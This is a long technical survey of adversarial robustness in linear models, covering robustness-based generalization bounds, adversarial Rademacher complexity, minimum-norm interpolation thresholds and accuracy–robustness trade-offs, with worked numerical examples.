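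One example does favour the view of Xu and colleagues. They consider a kernel that gives any input a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to every other input. A support vector machine with this kernel can fit the training set, but it makes the same prediction for every new input, so with balanced classes its error stays at 50% however much data it has. The penalty still limits the effect of small moves in feature space, but this kernel turns even a tiny change to an input into a large move there.

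### A bound for any learning algorithm

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, extend the idea to other algorithms and to finite samples. Before seeing the data, divide the set of all possible examples into K cells. An algorithm is (K, τ)-robust if, whenever a training example shares a cell with any other possible example, the trained model's losses on the two differ by at most τ. (Xu and Mannor write ε for τ, which is a difference in loss and not a distance.) If the loss never exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

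|test loss − training loss| ≤ τ + M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)

where the test loss is the expected loss on a new example.

The two terms come from two sources of error. If the training set had exactly the right fraction of examples in each cell, we could replace each new example with a training example from its cell, and the loss would change by at most τ. The actual fractions differ from the right ones by chance. A standard inequality bounds the sum of these differences by the square root, and each unit of difference changes the loss by at most M.

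For lasso, Xu and Mannor compare the solution with w = 0. The objective at zero is Y, the mean squared target, and the solution can't do worse, so λ‖w‖_1 ≤ Y. In a cell where every feature and the target vary by at most h, the absolute error therefore varies by at most

τ = h(1 + Y/λ)

For a support vector machine with penalty λ‖w‖_2², the objective at zero is 1, so the solution has ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1/√λ, and the hinge loss varies within a cell by at most the cell's diameter divided by √λ. In both cases the penalty only caps the norm of the weights. Xu and Mannor get a similar result for regression that limits ‖w‖_2 directly instead of penalizing it.

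The cap can be loose. With Y = 1, λ = 0.1 and h = 0.1, τ is 1.1, while a model that always predicts zero has a mean absolute error of at most 1. If the fitted weights have an l1 norm of 2, we can use that value instead, and τ falls to 0.3.

The link to adversarial robustness is more direct for classification error. If every training example lies farther than h from the decision boundary, no move of length h or less changes its predicted label, and τ is zero for cells of diameter h. If some examples lie closer, Xu and Mannor add the fraction that do to the bound. A classifier that resists small attacks on most of its training examples therefore has a test error close to its training error if n is large compared with the number of cells.

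The argument only needs the fraction of examples in each cell to converge, so it also works for some dependent data. Xu and Mannor prove a version for Markov chains, in which each example depends on the one before, and *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) extends the bound to data from graphs.

Xu and Mannor also prove that an algorithm generalizes if and only if it is "weakly robust", and conclude that robustness is fundamental for learning to work. This result is less informative than it sounds, because weak robustness is almost the definition of generalizing. It requires the average loss on nearly all possible test sets to be hardly larger than the training loss as n grows, and it no longer involves small changes to individual examples.

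### Too many cells

The difficulty is the size of K. With 10 features between 0 and 1, cells of side 0.1 and two labels, K is 2 × 10^10. With 100,000 training examples, the square-root term is more than 500 times the largest possible loss, and it doesn't fall below that loss until n reaches about 28 billion. The pairing argument also fails because K is so large. If the examples are spread evenly over the cells, 100,000 training examples and 100,000 test examples form about half a pair on average.

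Larger cells don't solve the problem. Cells of side 0.5 reduce K to 2,048 and the square-root term to about 0.17 times M, but their diagonal is 1.58, so with ‖w‖_2 = 1 the hinge loss can vary by up to 1.58 within a cell.

Xu and Mannor asked whether one could let the cells depend on the data. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, keep the cells fixed but count only those that contain at least one training example. If there are k of them, the square-root term becomes

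ζ[(√2 + 1)√A + 2A], with A = k ln(2K/δ)/n

where ζ is the trained model's largest loss. K now appears only inside a logarithm. Earlier work had shown that the √K term is unavoidable for the worst possible distribution, so an improvement had to use information about the actual data.

The table compares the two terms for a largest loss of 1 and 95% confidence.

| Cells K | Occupied cells k | Examples n | Xu and Mannor's term | Kawaguchi and colleagues' term |
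|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^10 | 100 | 100,000 | 527 | 0.45 |
| 2 × 10^10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 527 | 1.8 |
| 2 × 10^10 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 527 | 67 |
| 100 | 30 | 60,000 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The newer term is far smaller when K is huge, but it is still above 1 unless the data are concentrated in a few hundred cells. The last row comes from an experiment in which Kawaguchi and colleagues projected image datasets onto three random directions. That left 100 cells, of which the data occupied fewer than 30. They present the new bound as much tighter because k is much smaller than K. But the new formula has larger constants and a logarithm, so if both formulas use the same largest loss, the older bound is tighter here unless the data occupy at most two cells.

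They also report that k is tiny compared with K when the cells divide the original images. This is bound to happen, since k can't exceed n. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so cells of side 0.1 give K = 10^784, whose natural logarithm is about 1,800. With 60,000 images, the new term is below 1 only if all the images fall into three cells or fewer.

The improvement is real when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. In Kawaguchi and colleagues' lasso example, the features have d dimensions but most of the variation is in p of them. With 10 cells along each axis, p = 2 and d = 10, the data occupy on the order of 1,000 of the 10^11 cells. The new term then falls below 1 at roughly 270,000 examples, while the old term does so only above 10^11.

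Later work moves away from this approach. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model can generalize well even if it doesn't come from a robust algorithm. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the earlier bounds can't be computed exactly from a training set, since τ depends on the loss at unseen inputs. It replaces τ with a measure of how the data distribution spreads over the cells. The new bound is computable, but for a fixed number of cells it doesn't shrink to zero as n grows. Using about √n cells gives the best rate, n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

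According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), the published values of this bound use cells made by clustering the training set, which seems to violate the theorem's conditions. With randomly placed clusters, which are valid, the bound was vacuous even in the best of five attempts. Clustering separate unlabelled data is also valid and gave clusters almost identical to the original ones, but it requires extra data. In any case, a bound without τ no longer explains generalization by robustness.

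### Lasso is robust but not stable

Algorithmic stability is another explanation of generalization. An algorithm is stable if removing or replacing one training example barely changes the model it learns. Stability compares two models at the same input, while Xu and Mannor's robustness compares one model's losses at two nearby inputs.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, prove that no algorithm can be both sparse and stable. Lasso is sparse, so it can't be stable, while regression with a squared l2 penalty is stable and so can't be sparse.

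When two features are nearly identical, replacing one training example can greatly change a lasso model's predictions. Suppose 999 training examples have features (1, 1) and target 1, and one more has features (1, 0) and target 1. Lasso with λ = 0.1 gives the weights (0.95, 0), because the first feature also helps fit the last example. If we change that example's features to (0, 1), the weights become (0, 0.95), and the prediction for an input of (1, 0) drops from 0.95 to 0. The same would happen with a million examples. Ridge with the same λ gives weights of about (0.479, 0.474), and replacing the example swaps them, so the prediction for (1, 0) drops only from about 0.479 to 0.474.

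Lasso still satisfies Xu and Mannor's definition in this example. Both sets of weights have an l1 norm of 0.95, so either model's absolute error changes by at most 0.195 when every feature and the target move by up to 0.1. Lasso's instability raises the average error only slightly if inputs like (1, 0) are as rare among new examples as in the training set. Stability in this strict sense therefore isn't necessary for generalization, and the robustness argument covers some algorithms that the stability argument doesn't. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that an algorithm can also be stable without being robust.

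### Does robust error generalize too?

So far the question has been whether robust training gives a low error on unchanged test inputs. If an adversary will also attack the test inputs, it also matters whether a low robust error on the training set carries over to new examples. It often doesn't for neural networks. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite an image classifier with 96% accuracy on attacked training images but 47% on attacked test images.

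They analyse this gap with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit noise. Each training example gets a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity is the largest value of (1/n)Σσ_i × score_i that any model in the class achieves, averaged over the random signs. For a loss between 0 and B, the robust test loss exceeds the robust training loss by at most 2B times the complexity of the robust losses, plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. For the hinge and logistic losses, the complexity of the robust losses is at most the complexity of the scores after the attack.

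For a linear model, the attack lowers every score by ε‖w‖_*. This changes the sum above by −ε‖w‖_* times the average of the random signs, which is typically about 1/√n in size. The complexity therefore rises by at most

εW_* / (2√n)

where W_* is the largest dual norm of any weight vector in the class. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, prove this for attacks limited in any l_r norm and weights limited to an l_p norm of at most W. In that case

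W_* = W × max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1)

They also prove that the complexity after the attack is at least as large as without it, and at least εW_*/(2√(2n)), so the dimension factor is unavoidable. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) still describes this as the best-known result for linear models.

The dimension factor disappears when 1/r + 1/p is at least 1, where the attack is bounded in the l_r norm and the weights in the l_p norm. For an l-infinity attack, this requires limiting the l1 norm of the weights, because limiting only the l2 norm brings in a factor of √d. For an l2 attack, either limit works. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the learner should penalize the dual of the attack norm or an l_p norm with a smaller p. The equivalence theorems also produce the dual-norm penalty.

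The factor of √d matters less when the inputs are themselves long vectors. With 10,000 examples, 10,000 features of size about 1, weights with an l2 norm of at most 1, and an l-infinity attack of 0.1, the complexity is about 1 without an adversary, and the attack adds at most 0.05. In general, the attack's relative contribution is about half the ratio of its l2 length to that of the inputs. If only 100 features are nonzero in each example, as with word counts, the attack is as long as the input, and it adds 0.05 to a complexity of about 0.1.

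Limiting the l1 norm to 1 instead reduces the attack's contribution to 0.0005, but this limit is much stricter. If good predictions require a model like the earlier one with 10,000 equal weights, the l1 limit must be 100 and the contribution is 0.05 again. An l1 penalty therefore helps most when a few features are enough for good predictions. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, l1 regularization reduced the robust generalization error, and the gap between robust training and test error grew with the number of features.

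Other measures of complexity may not reflect the effect of the adversary. Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Cullina and colleagues that the VC dimension of linear classifiers, which depends on the number of features and not on the size of the weights, doesn't increase under attack. All these results are about whole classes of models and don't establish how much more data a robust classifier needs on a particular problem. For two well-separated Gaussian classes, Schmidt and colleagues showed that ordinary classification needs only a constant number of examples, whereas robust classification needs a number proportional to √d.

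## What does adversarial training do when there are more features than examples?

With more features than examples, a linear model can usually fit the training data exactly in infinitely many ways. If the per-example budget is small enough, adversarial training returns the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. Whether this model resists attacks on new data depends on the norm that limits the attacker, and a model that doesn't fit the training data exactly can be more robust.

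### Fitting the training data exactly

A linear model interpolates if it fits every training example exactly. Its d weights must then solve n equations, one per example. If d is larger than n and no row of the data matrix is a linear combination of the others, there are infinitely many solutions. The minimum-norm interpolator is the solution with the smallest norm, so it depends on which norm is used. For a single example with features (2, 1) and target 5, the interpolator with the smallest l2 norm has weights (2, 1), and the one with the smallest l1 norm has weights (2.5, 0).

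Statisticians traditionally saw an exact fit to noisy data as a sign of overfitting. Interest in interpolators, models that fit their training data exactly, grew when large neural networks turned out to do this and still predict well. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) cites interpolating estimators that achieve the best possible rate for clean error.

Some familiar methods lead to minimum-norm interpolators. As λ shrinks to zero, ridge approaches the interpolator with the smallest l2 norm, and lasso approaches one with the smallest l1 norm. Gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss, started from zero weights, also converges to the interpolator with the smallest l2 norm.

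### The interpolation threshold

Ridge and lasso only approach interpolation in the limit, but adversarial training reaches it at a positive ε. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if the rows of the data matrix are linearly independent, the interpolator with the smallest dual norm minimizes the worst-case squared loss for every ε up to a threshold and for no larger ε. The threshold is

ε̄ = 1 / (n × max |α_i|)

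where α is the list of n numbers that maximizes α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1, measured in the norm that limits the adversary.

Each α_i is the rate at which the smallest possible norm falls if the model may miss the target of example i by a small amount t. Such an error raises that example's worst-case loss, (|r_i| + ε‖w‖_*)², by about 2ε‖w‖_*t. The norm falls by at most |α_i|t, which lowers each of the n losses by at most about 2ε²‖w‖_*|α_i|t. Giving up the exact fit therefore reduces the total loss only if nε|α_i| is greater than 1. Under lasso or ridge, the error adds only t² to the loss, which is negligible for small t, so giving up the exact fit lowers the objective at any λ above zero.

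In the earlier example with two features, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 2), both targets are 2, and the weights (2, 1) fit exactly. Against an l-infinity adversary, α is (1, 0.5), so the threshold is 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5. This agrees with the earlier result that the fit was no longer exact at ε = 0.6.

The proof in the paper uses subgradients, which extend the idea of a slope to functions with corners. The absolute value |r_i| has a corner at zero, where any slope between −1 and 1 counts as a subgradient. At the interpolator all n residuals sit at this corner, and the subgradients of the worst-case loss have the form

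2ε‖ŵ‖_* ( Xᵀρ/n + εXᵀα )

where ŵ is the interpolator and each ρ_i can be any number between −1 and 1. A convex function has its minimum wherever zero is one of its subgradients. Setting ρ = −nεα makes the expression zero, and this ρ is allowed exactly when nε|α_i| ≤ 1 for every example. For larger ε, no allowed ρ works, because the rows are linearly independent. (If several lists α are optimal, the one whose largest entry is smallest sets the threshold.)

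An earlier preprint by Ribeiro and colleagues gives a simpler condition, that ε be smaller than the smallest nonzero absolute value in the data matrix. This condition isn't sufficient, because in the two-feature example it allows any ε below 1, but the exact fit ends at 0.5.

### One data point

With a single example, a per-example budget is the same as a shared budget, so the earlier calculation with x = 1 and y = 2 carries over. If y = 1, ‖x‖_2 = 1 and the limit is in l2, the best weights are a multiple a of x, because any part of w perpendicular to x adds to the norm without changing the prediction. As before, the fit is exact (a = 1) for any ε below 1 and the weights are zero for any ε above 1. Ridge gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks smoothly as λ grows.

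With one example, the interpolation threshold equals the radius at which all the weights become zero, so the solution jumps from an exact fit to all-zero weights. With more examples, there is usually a range of radii between the two. In the two-feature case, the exact fit ends at ε = 0.5 and the weights reach zero at ε = 1.

### Experiments on synthetic and wheat data

Ribeiro and colleagues generated 60 examples with 200 independent normal features and noisy linear targets. As they lowered the perturbation limit ε, the training error of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the computed threshold, for both l2 and l-infinity limits, whereas the training errors of ridge and lasso declined gradually as the penalty weight λ fell. The abrupt drop also appeared in their four other settings, including random nonlinear features of the diabetes data.

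In one of these settings, the wheat dataset, Ribeiro and colleagues trained on half of the wheat lines, tested on the other half, and used between 1,000 and 16,000 genetic markers as features. With 1,000 markers, lasso and l-infinity adversarial training, each at the best setting in a grid, predicted much better than the interpolator with the smallest l1 norm. The gap closed as they added markers. The l2 versions of these methods showed the same pattern. The interpolator with the smallest l2 norm did better than the one with the smallest l1 norm at 1,000 markers, but worse when there were many.

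The tuned methods had an advantage, because a small enough ε or λ reproduces the interpolator or comes close to it. Even so, tuning helped little once there were many more markers than plants.

An ε set to guarantee accuracy on clean inputs will normally exceed the threshold. Under the earlier guarantee for l-infinity adversarial training, the error against the noise-free targets shrinks as n grows. Below the threshold, the model interpolates and reproduces the noise in the targets, so its error by this measure stays at the noise variance, which is too large to satisfy the guarantee when n is large.

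### Matched and mismatched norms

An adversary with radius ε can raise any linear model's root-mean-square test error by at most ε‖w‖_*. Ribeiro and colleagues use this to bound the interpolator's test error under attack. They also show that ‖ŵ‖_* is at most the mean absolute target divided by the threshold ε̄, so a high threshold guarantees a small norm. In their simulations with 60 examples, the threshold rose as they added features.

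Adding features to a fixed dataset can never raise the smallest norm among models that fit it, since a model can give the new features zero weight. More features therefore make the interpolator less sensitive, provided that it minimizes the dual of the norm that limits the attack. If it minimizes another norm, more features can make it more sensitive. According to the same paper, Ribeiro and Schön (2023) studied the interpolator with the smallest l2 norm under an l-infinity attack. In that case, the bound on the extra error grows with √d, where d is the number of features, because the l1 norm of a vector can be up to √d times its l2 norm.

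For example, take one training example with target 1 and a single feature equal to 1, then add 100 features equal to 0.5.

| Interpolator | Largest shift by an l2 attack of radius 1 | Largest shift by an l-infinity attack of radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | 1 |
| 101 features, smallest l2 norm | 0.20 | 1.96 |
| 101 features, smallest l1 norm | 1 | 1 |

The interpolator with the smallest l2 norm spreads its weight over all the features. This makes it five times less sensitive to an l2 attack but almost twice as sensitive to an l-infinity attack. The interpolator with the smallest l1 norm puts no weight on the new features.

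### Interpolation can hurt without any noise

A small norm limits how much an attack adds to the error, but it doesn't make the interpolator the best choice. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, compare the interpolator with ridge regression. Their features are independent standard normal variables, and the targets are a noiseless linear function of them with a true weight vector of length 1. They train both models on unattacked data and attack the test inputs with l2 perturbations of up to 0.4. The attacks must be perpendicular to the true weights, so they never change the right answer.

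They derive the limiting errors as n and d grow in a fixed ratio, and simulations with 1,000 examples closely match these limits. The table uses their formula, with λ chosen to minimize the robust error.

| Features per example | Model | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Smallest l2 norm interpolator | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Ridge, λ ≈ 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 8 | Smallest l2 norm interpolator | 0.88 | 1.09 |
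| 8 | Ridge, λ ≈ 60 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| any | All weights zero | 1 | 1 |

Ridge has higher clean error but lower robust error in both cases. To explain this, Donhauser and colleagues split the learned weights into a part along the true weights and a part perpendicular to them. Clean error counts errors in both parts equally. Robust error counts the perpendicular part more heavily because it is the only part the attacker can exploit. With two features per example, the interpolator recovers half of the true weight vector, and its perpendicular part has length 0.5. Ridge with λ = 0.2 recovers only 0.43 of the true vector but shortens the perpendicular part to 0.43, which reduces robust error by more than the lower recovery increases it.

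The gain is small with two features per example. With eight, the interpolator does worse than a model that always predicts zero, and the best ridge model does barely better than that model. These data have no structure that would let a model learn 8,000 weights from 1,000 examples, so the comparison at that ratio is mostly between models that predict poorly.

The result is compatible with the finding that extra features make the interpolator less sensitive. As the number of features per example grows from two to eight, the gap between the interpolator's root-mean-square errors with and without an attack falls from 0.17 to 0.11. The robust error still rises because the clean error rises by more than the gap shrinks.

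Donhauser and colleagues also write that l2 adversarial training in its usual form prevents interpolation in regression, which seems to contradict the threshold theorem. Their claim is true of the attacked examples, since any nonzero weights have a positive worst-case loss, but the model can still fit the original examples exactly. For their data with 1,000 examples and 8,000 features, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.8, so adversarial training at ε = 0.4 returns the interpolator in the table. Its average worst-case loss is 0.02 on the training set and about 1.1 on new data. Here, training against the same attack used at test time doesn't protect the model, and a larger radius or an added ridge penalty would do better.

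*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* notes that earlier theoretical results on particular interpolators leave open whether other interpolating estimators might be more robust.

### More parameters with the same inputs

In a linear model, adding parameters means adding features, which also changes the inputs that the adversary can attack. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) separates the number of parameters from the number of inputs by using a random features model, which is a two-layer neural network whose first-layer weights are drawn at random and then fixed. The first layer computes N nonlinear functions of the d inputs, and training learns only the linear combination of these functions, so the number of parameters N can grow while the inputs stay the same.

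The true relationship is linear with a weight vector of length 1, plus noise. The adversary changes the original inputs within an l2 radius ε, both in training and at test time. For large models, Hassani and Javanmard show that the worst-case loss is again approximately the square of the sum of |r_i| and ε times a norm of the learned weights. The norm now depends on the random first layer, because a change to the input moves many of the N functions together. They also derive the exact limit of the robust error, which agrees with simulations using 100 inputs and 300 examples.

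Without an adversary, the test error is lowest when N is infinitely large. With one, the best N is usually finite:

- With no noise and ε up to 0.5, the robust error is lowest at some finite N larger than n, and then rises.
- With ε = 0.1 and at least 100 examples per input, at one of the noise levels they plot, it rises with N over the whole range.
- With ε of 1 or more, it rises to a peak at some N larger than n and then falls, but always stays above the error of a model that predicts zero.

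The last finding is weak evidence about overparameterization, because an attack with ε = 1 can shift the prediction of the true weights by as much as the standard deviation of the noise-free targets. Without noise, the true weights have a robust error of 1, the same as zero weights. With a noise variance of 0.5, their robust error is about 2.6, compared with 1.5 for zero weights, so no sensible training method should produce weights close to the true ones at that radius. The results for weaker attacks are better evidence that extra parameters can hurt.

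Other researchers have proved that a model needs many parameters to interpolate smoothly, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. But Hassani and Javanmard point out that this result applies only to models that interpolate. A smaller model that misses some training targets can also be smooth, and may have a lower robust error.

### Where gradient descent ends up in classification

In classification, a model interpolates if it labels every training example correctly. If some weights still do this after the attack, the data are robustly separable. No finite weights then minimize the worst-case logistic loss, as in the earlier two-example dataset, so the outcome depends on the direction in which the training algorithm moves the weights.

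Li and colleagues (2020) proved where gradient descent goes, as Donhauser and colleagues report. On robustly separable data, the weights approach the direction of the robust maximum-margin classifier, which solves

min ‖w‖_2, subject to y_i(w·x_i) − ε‖w‖_* ≥ 1 for every i

Among weight vectors of l2 length 1, adversarial training finds the one that maximizes the smallest score after the attack. The attack lowers each score by ε‖w‖_*. For an l2 attack, this reduction is the same for all candidates, so adversarial training ends in the same direction as ordinary training. For an l-infinity attack, the reduction is ε‖w‖_1, which favours sparse weights.

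Suppose a linear model with no intercept is trained on a single example, x = (1, 0.5) with label +1. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights along x, in the ratio 2 to 1. With an l-infinity attack of 0.25, each step is proportional to (0.75, 0.25), so the ratio approaches 3 to 1. The resulting classifier is more robust to l-infinity attacks, but the most robust one uses only the first feature. Adversarial training doesn't find it because gradient descent still tends toward weights with a small l2 norm, even though robustness to l-infinity attacks requires a small l1 norm.

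Faghri and colleagues (2021) study how the optimizer affects the robustness of linear models. Two other update rules show the effect here. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, while sign descent changes every weight by the same amount. The table gives the distance from the example to the decision boundary in each norm, which is the size of the smallest attack that can change the label.

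| Training method | Ratio of weights | l-infinity distance | l2 distance | l1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | 1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent with an l-infinity attack of 0.25 | 3 to 1 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Gradient descent | 2 to 1 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Sign descent | 1 to 1 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.5 |

Without adversarial training, coordinate descent gives the best protection against l-infinity attacks, gradient descent against l2 attacks, and sign descent against l1 attacks.

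A large margin on the training set does not guarantee a low robust error on new data. Donhauser and colleagues trained logistic regression against l-infinity attacks of size 0.1 with 1,000 examples and 8,000 features, where only the first feature determines the label. Adding a ridge penalty or stopping gradient descent early gave lower clean and robust errors than the robust maximum-margin classifier. An attack of size 0.1 moves about 8% of the examples across the true boundary, which acts like label noise, but the result was the same when they allowed only attacks that leave the true label unchanged.

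The following explanation is a conjecture supported by simulations. In high dimensions the training examples are nearly orthogonal, so raising the smallest margin requires some weight on features that suit each example. This spreads the weights and raises their l1 norm relative to their l2 norm. A stronger ridge penalty keeps the weights small enough that the logistic loss is nearly linear and depends on the average margin instead of the smallest. A sparse weight vector can then do well even if a few examples have small or negative margins.

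Flipping some of the training labels had a similar effect. With enough wrong labels, the data were no longer robustly separable, and the unpenalized classifier's robust error fell. Donhauser and colleagues don't recommend adding label noise, because a well-chosen ridge penalty always gave a lower robust error.

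## How much accuracy does robustness cost a linear model in high dimensions?

For Gaussian data, we can calculate the clean and robust error of a linear model exactly, and so measure how much accuracy is lost by making it robust. Given unlimited data, the most robust model often has a higher clean error than the most accurate one. With only a few examples per feature, adversarial training can lower both errors, because smaller weights also pick up less noise.

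### Clean and robust error for two Gaussian classes

Suppose two classes are equally common, and each feature has variance 1 and is independent of the others within a class. The features have means μ in the class labelled +1 and −μ in the other. For a classifier that predicts the sign of w·x, the score y(w·x) then follows a normal distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖_2. The classifier is wrong when the score is negative, and an attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖_*. So

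clean error = Φ(−w·μ / ‖w‖_2)

robust error = Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖_*) / ‖w‖_2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, give the general version for features with any covariance matrix Σ, which has √(wᵀΣw) in place of ‖w‖_2.

In this example, one strong feature has mean 1, 24 weak features each have mean 0.2, and the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2. The table shows the errors when the strong feature has weight 1.

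| Weight on each weak feature | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (weights equal to the means) | 8.1% | 28.4% |
| 0.1 | 9.2% | 23.6% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% | 21.9% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 21.2% |

Together the weak features carry almost as much information as the strong one, but the attacker can shift each of them by its whole mean, leaving only noise. Most of the gain in robustness requires only a small increase in clean error. Halving the weak weights from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the clean error by about 1 percentage point and lowers the robust error by almost 5. Reducing them from 0.05 to zero raises the clean error by 4.5 points and lowers the robust error by less than 1.

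The classifiers at both ends of the table are the best possible. Weights equal to the means give the lowest clean error that any classifier can reach on these data. The most robust weights against an l-infinity attack come from subtracting ε from the absolute value of each mean and setting the weight to zero if the result is negative, which here leaves only the strong feature. No nonlinear classifier does better under this attack, because the attacker can move each feature by 0.2 toward the other class. The classes then differ only in the first feature, with means of 0.8 and −0.8, and the lowest possible error is Φ(−0.8), or 21.2%.

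Since the classifier with the lowest clean error is essentially unique, no classifier can have both a clean error of 8.1% and a robust error of 21.2%. According to Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, Tsipras and colleagues had already constructed a problem in 2018 in which no predictor achieves both the best clean and the best robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues found other problems in which one predictor does well on both and the trade-off appears only with finite data. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, credit Dan and colleagues and Dobriban and colleagues, among others, with working out the lowest possible robust error for Gaussian classes.

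Whether robustness conflicts with accuracy depends on the attack. Under an l2 attack, ‖w‖_* is ‖w‖_2, and the robust error becomes Φ(ε − w·μ/‖w‖_2). The attack subtracts the same ε from w·μ/‖w‖_2 for every classifier, so the weights with the lowest clean error also have the lowest robust error. In the example, an l2 attack of 0.2 raises the best classifier's error from 8.1% to 11.5%, which is the lowest robust error any classifier can reach.

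That changes when the features have different variances. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second feature is the better predictor, but only because it varies so little, and an attacker can reverse its sign with a small change. The most accurate weights are in the ratio 1 to 40 and have a clean error of 1.3%, which rises to 91% under an l2 attack of 0.2. A classifier that uses only the first feature has a clean error of 15.9% and an error of 21.2% under the same attack. Setting the derivative of the robust error to zero shows that the most robust weights are proportional to (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ for some c that grows with the attack, while the most accurate ones are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. A ridge penalty adds a term of the same form as cI in regression.

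### The best possible trade-off in regression

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, consider targets y = w°·x + noise, where the features are independent standard normal variables and the noise has variance σ². The errors are mean squared errors, and the attack has an l2 limit of ε. For any weights w,

clean error C = σ² + ‖w − w°‖_2²

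robust error = C + 2ε√(2/π) ‖w‖_2 √C + ε²‖w‖_2²

This is the earlier expansion of the worst-case loss for normal residuals, where √(2/π) is about 0.8.

Javanmard and colleagues show that the models with the lowest robust error for a given clean error have the true weights, w°, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. Robustness therefore reduces accuracy even for someone who knows w° exactly. In the case they plot, the noise variance and the length of w° are both 1 (after rescaling) and ε is 0.5. The true weights have a clean error of 1 and a robust error of 2.05. Shrinking them by 10% changes these to 1.01 and 1.93. The robust error is lowest, at about 1.76, when the weights are about 52% of their true size, where the clean error is 1.23. Predicting zero for every case would give an error of 2 on both measures.

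### Replacing a random matrix with a few numbers

A learner with finite data doesn't know w°, and the weights it finds depend on every entry of a random data matrix. To predict its errors, researchers let n and d grow together with a fixed ratio n/d. In this limit, the errors of the individual weights don't average out the way they would with d fixed, but summary quantities such as the length of the weight vector converge to fixed values.

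The main tool for computing these values is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, a 2015 extension of an inequality that Gordon proved in 1988. Ordinary least squares is a simple example of how it works. Let z = w − w° be the error in the weights and e the noise vector, with variance σ². Least squares minimizes the length of Xz − e.

A length is the largest dot product with any vector u of length at most 1, so the problem is

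min over z, max over u of [ uᵀXz − u·e ]

The data matrix now appears only in the term uᵀXz. The theorem allows us to replace this term with

‖z‖_2 (g·u) + ‖u‖_2 (h·z)

where g and h are vectors of n and d independent standard normal numbers. If the objective is convex in z and concave in u, then, under some technical conditions, the new problem has the same limiting value as the old one, and its solution has the same limiting length. The matrix of n × d random numbers has become two random vectors.

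The rest is ordinary optimization. Fix the length of z at α. The best u points along αg − e, whose length is about √n × √(α² + σ²). The best z points opposite to h, whose length is about √d, so it contributes −α√d. What remains is a problem in one number:

min over α of [ √n √(α² + σ²) − α√d ]

Setting the derivative to zero gives α² = σ²d/(n − d), which is the known error of least squares for large n and d. With two examples per feature, the squared error in the weights equals the noise variance. As n approaches d, the error grows without limit.

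We can put this into the formulas for clean and robust error. The table uses the same noise level, true weights and attack as before.

| Examples per feature | Clean error of least squares | Robust error of least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5.00 | 10.24 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.28 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 2.05 |

With little data, the fitted weights contain a large random part. This part increases the clean error and lengthens the weight vector, so an attacker can change the model's output more with a perturbation of the same size.

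Adversarial training is harder to analyze because the length of w appears in every residual, so one must track that length as well as the distance from w to w°. The worst-case loss also contains both squares and absolute values of the residuals. Javanmard and colleagues first solve the inner maximum, then apply the theorem to get a min-max problem in five scalar variables. Taheri and colleagues need eight for classification with an l-infinity attack. A computer can solve these problems quickly because the objectives are convex in the variables to minimize and concave in the rest. In simulations with 1,000 features for regression, 400 for Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's classifiers and 200 for Taheri and colleagues', the predictions closely matched the measured errors.

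### How the regression trade-off moves with more data

Javanmard and colleagues fix the test attack radius at 0.5 and vary the radius used in training. Each training radius gives one pair of clean and robust errors, and these pairs form a curve. When n/d is small, the curve lies well above the best possible one, and it moves toward the best curve as n/d grows. They prove that as n/d goes to infinity, adversarial training can reach every point on the best curve with a suitable training radius.

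Adversarial training can lower clean error when there are few examples, but the effect reverses as the data grow. With fewer examples than features (n < d), a moderate training radius gives lower clean error than ordinary training, and the drop is steeper when n is close to d. A radius so small that the solution is still the minimum-norm interpolator has no effect. The benefit shrinks when n > d. At n = 10d, clean error is almost flat near a radius of zero and then rises quickly as the radius grows.

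The table above shows why this should happen. With two examples per feature, least squares has a clean error of 2 and a robust error of 4.10. Halving its weights lowers these to 1.5 and 2.32, because reducing the noise in the weights helps more than losing some of the signal hurts. With unlimited data the weights contain no noise, so shrinking them can only raise the clean error. Adversarial training also shrinks weights, though not all by the same factor.

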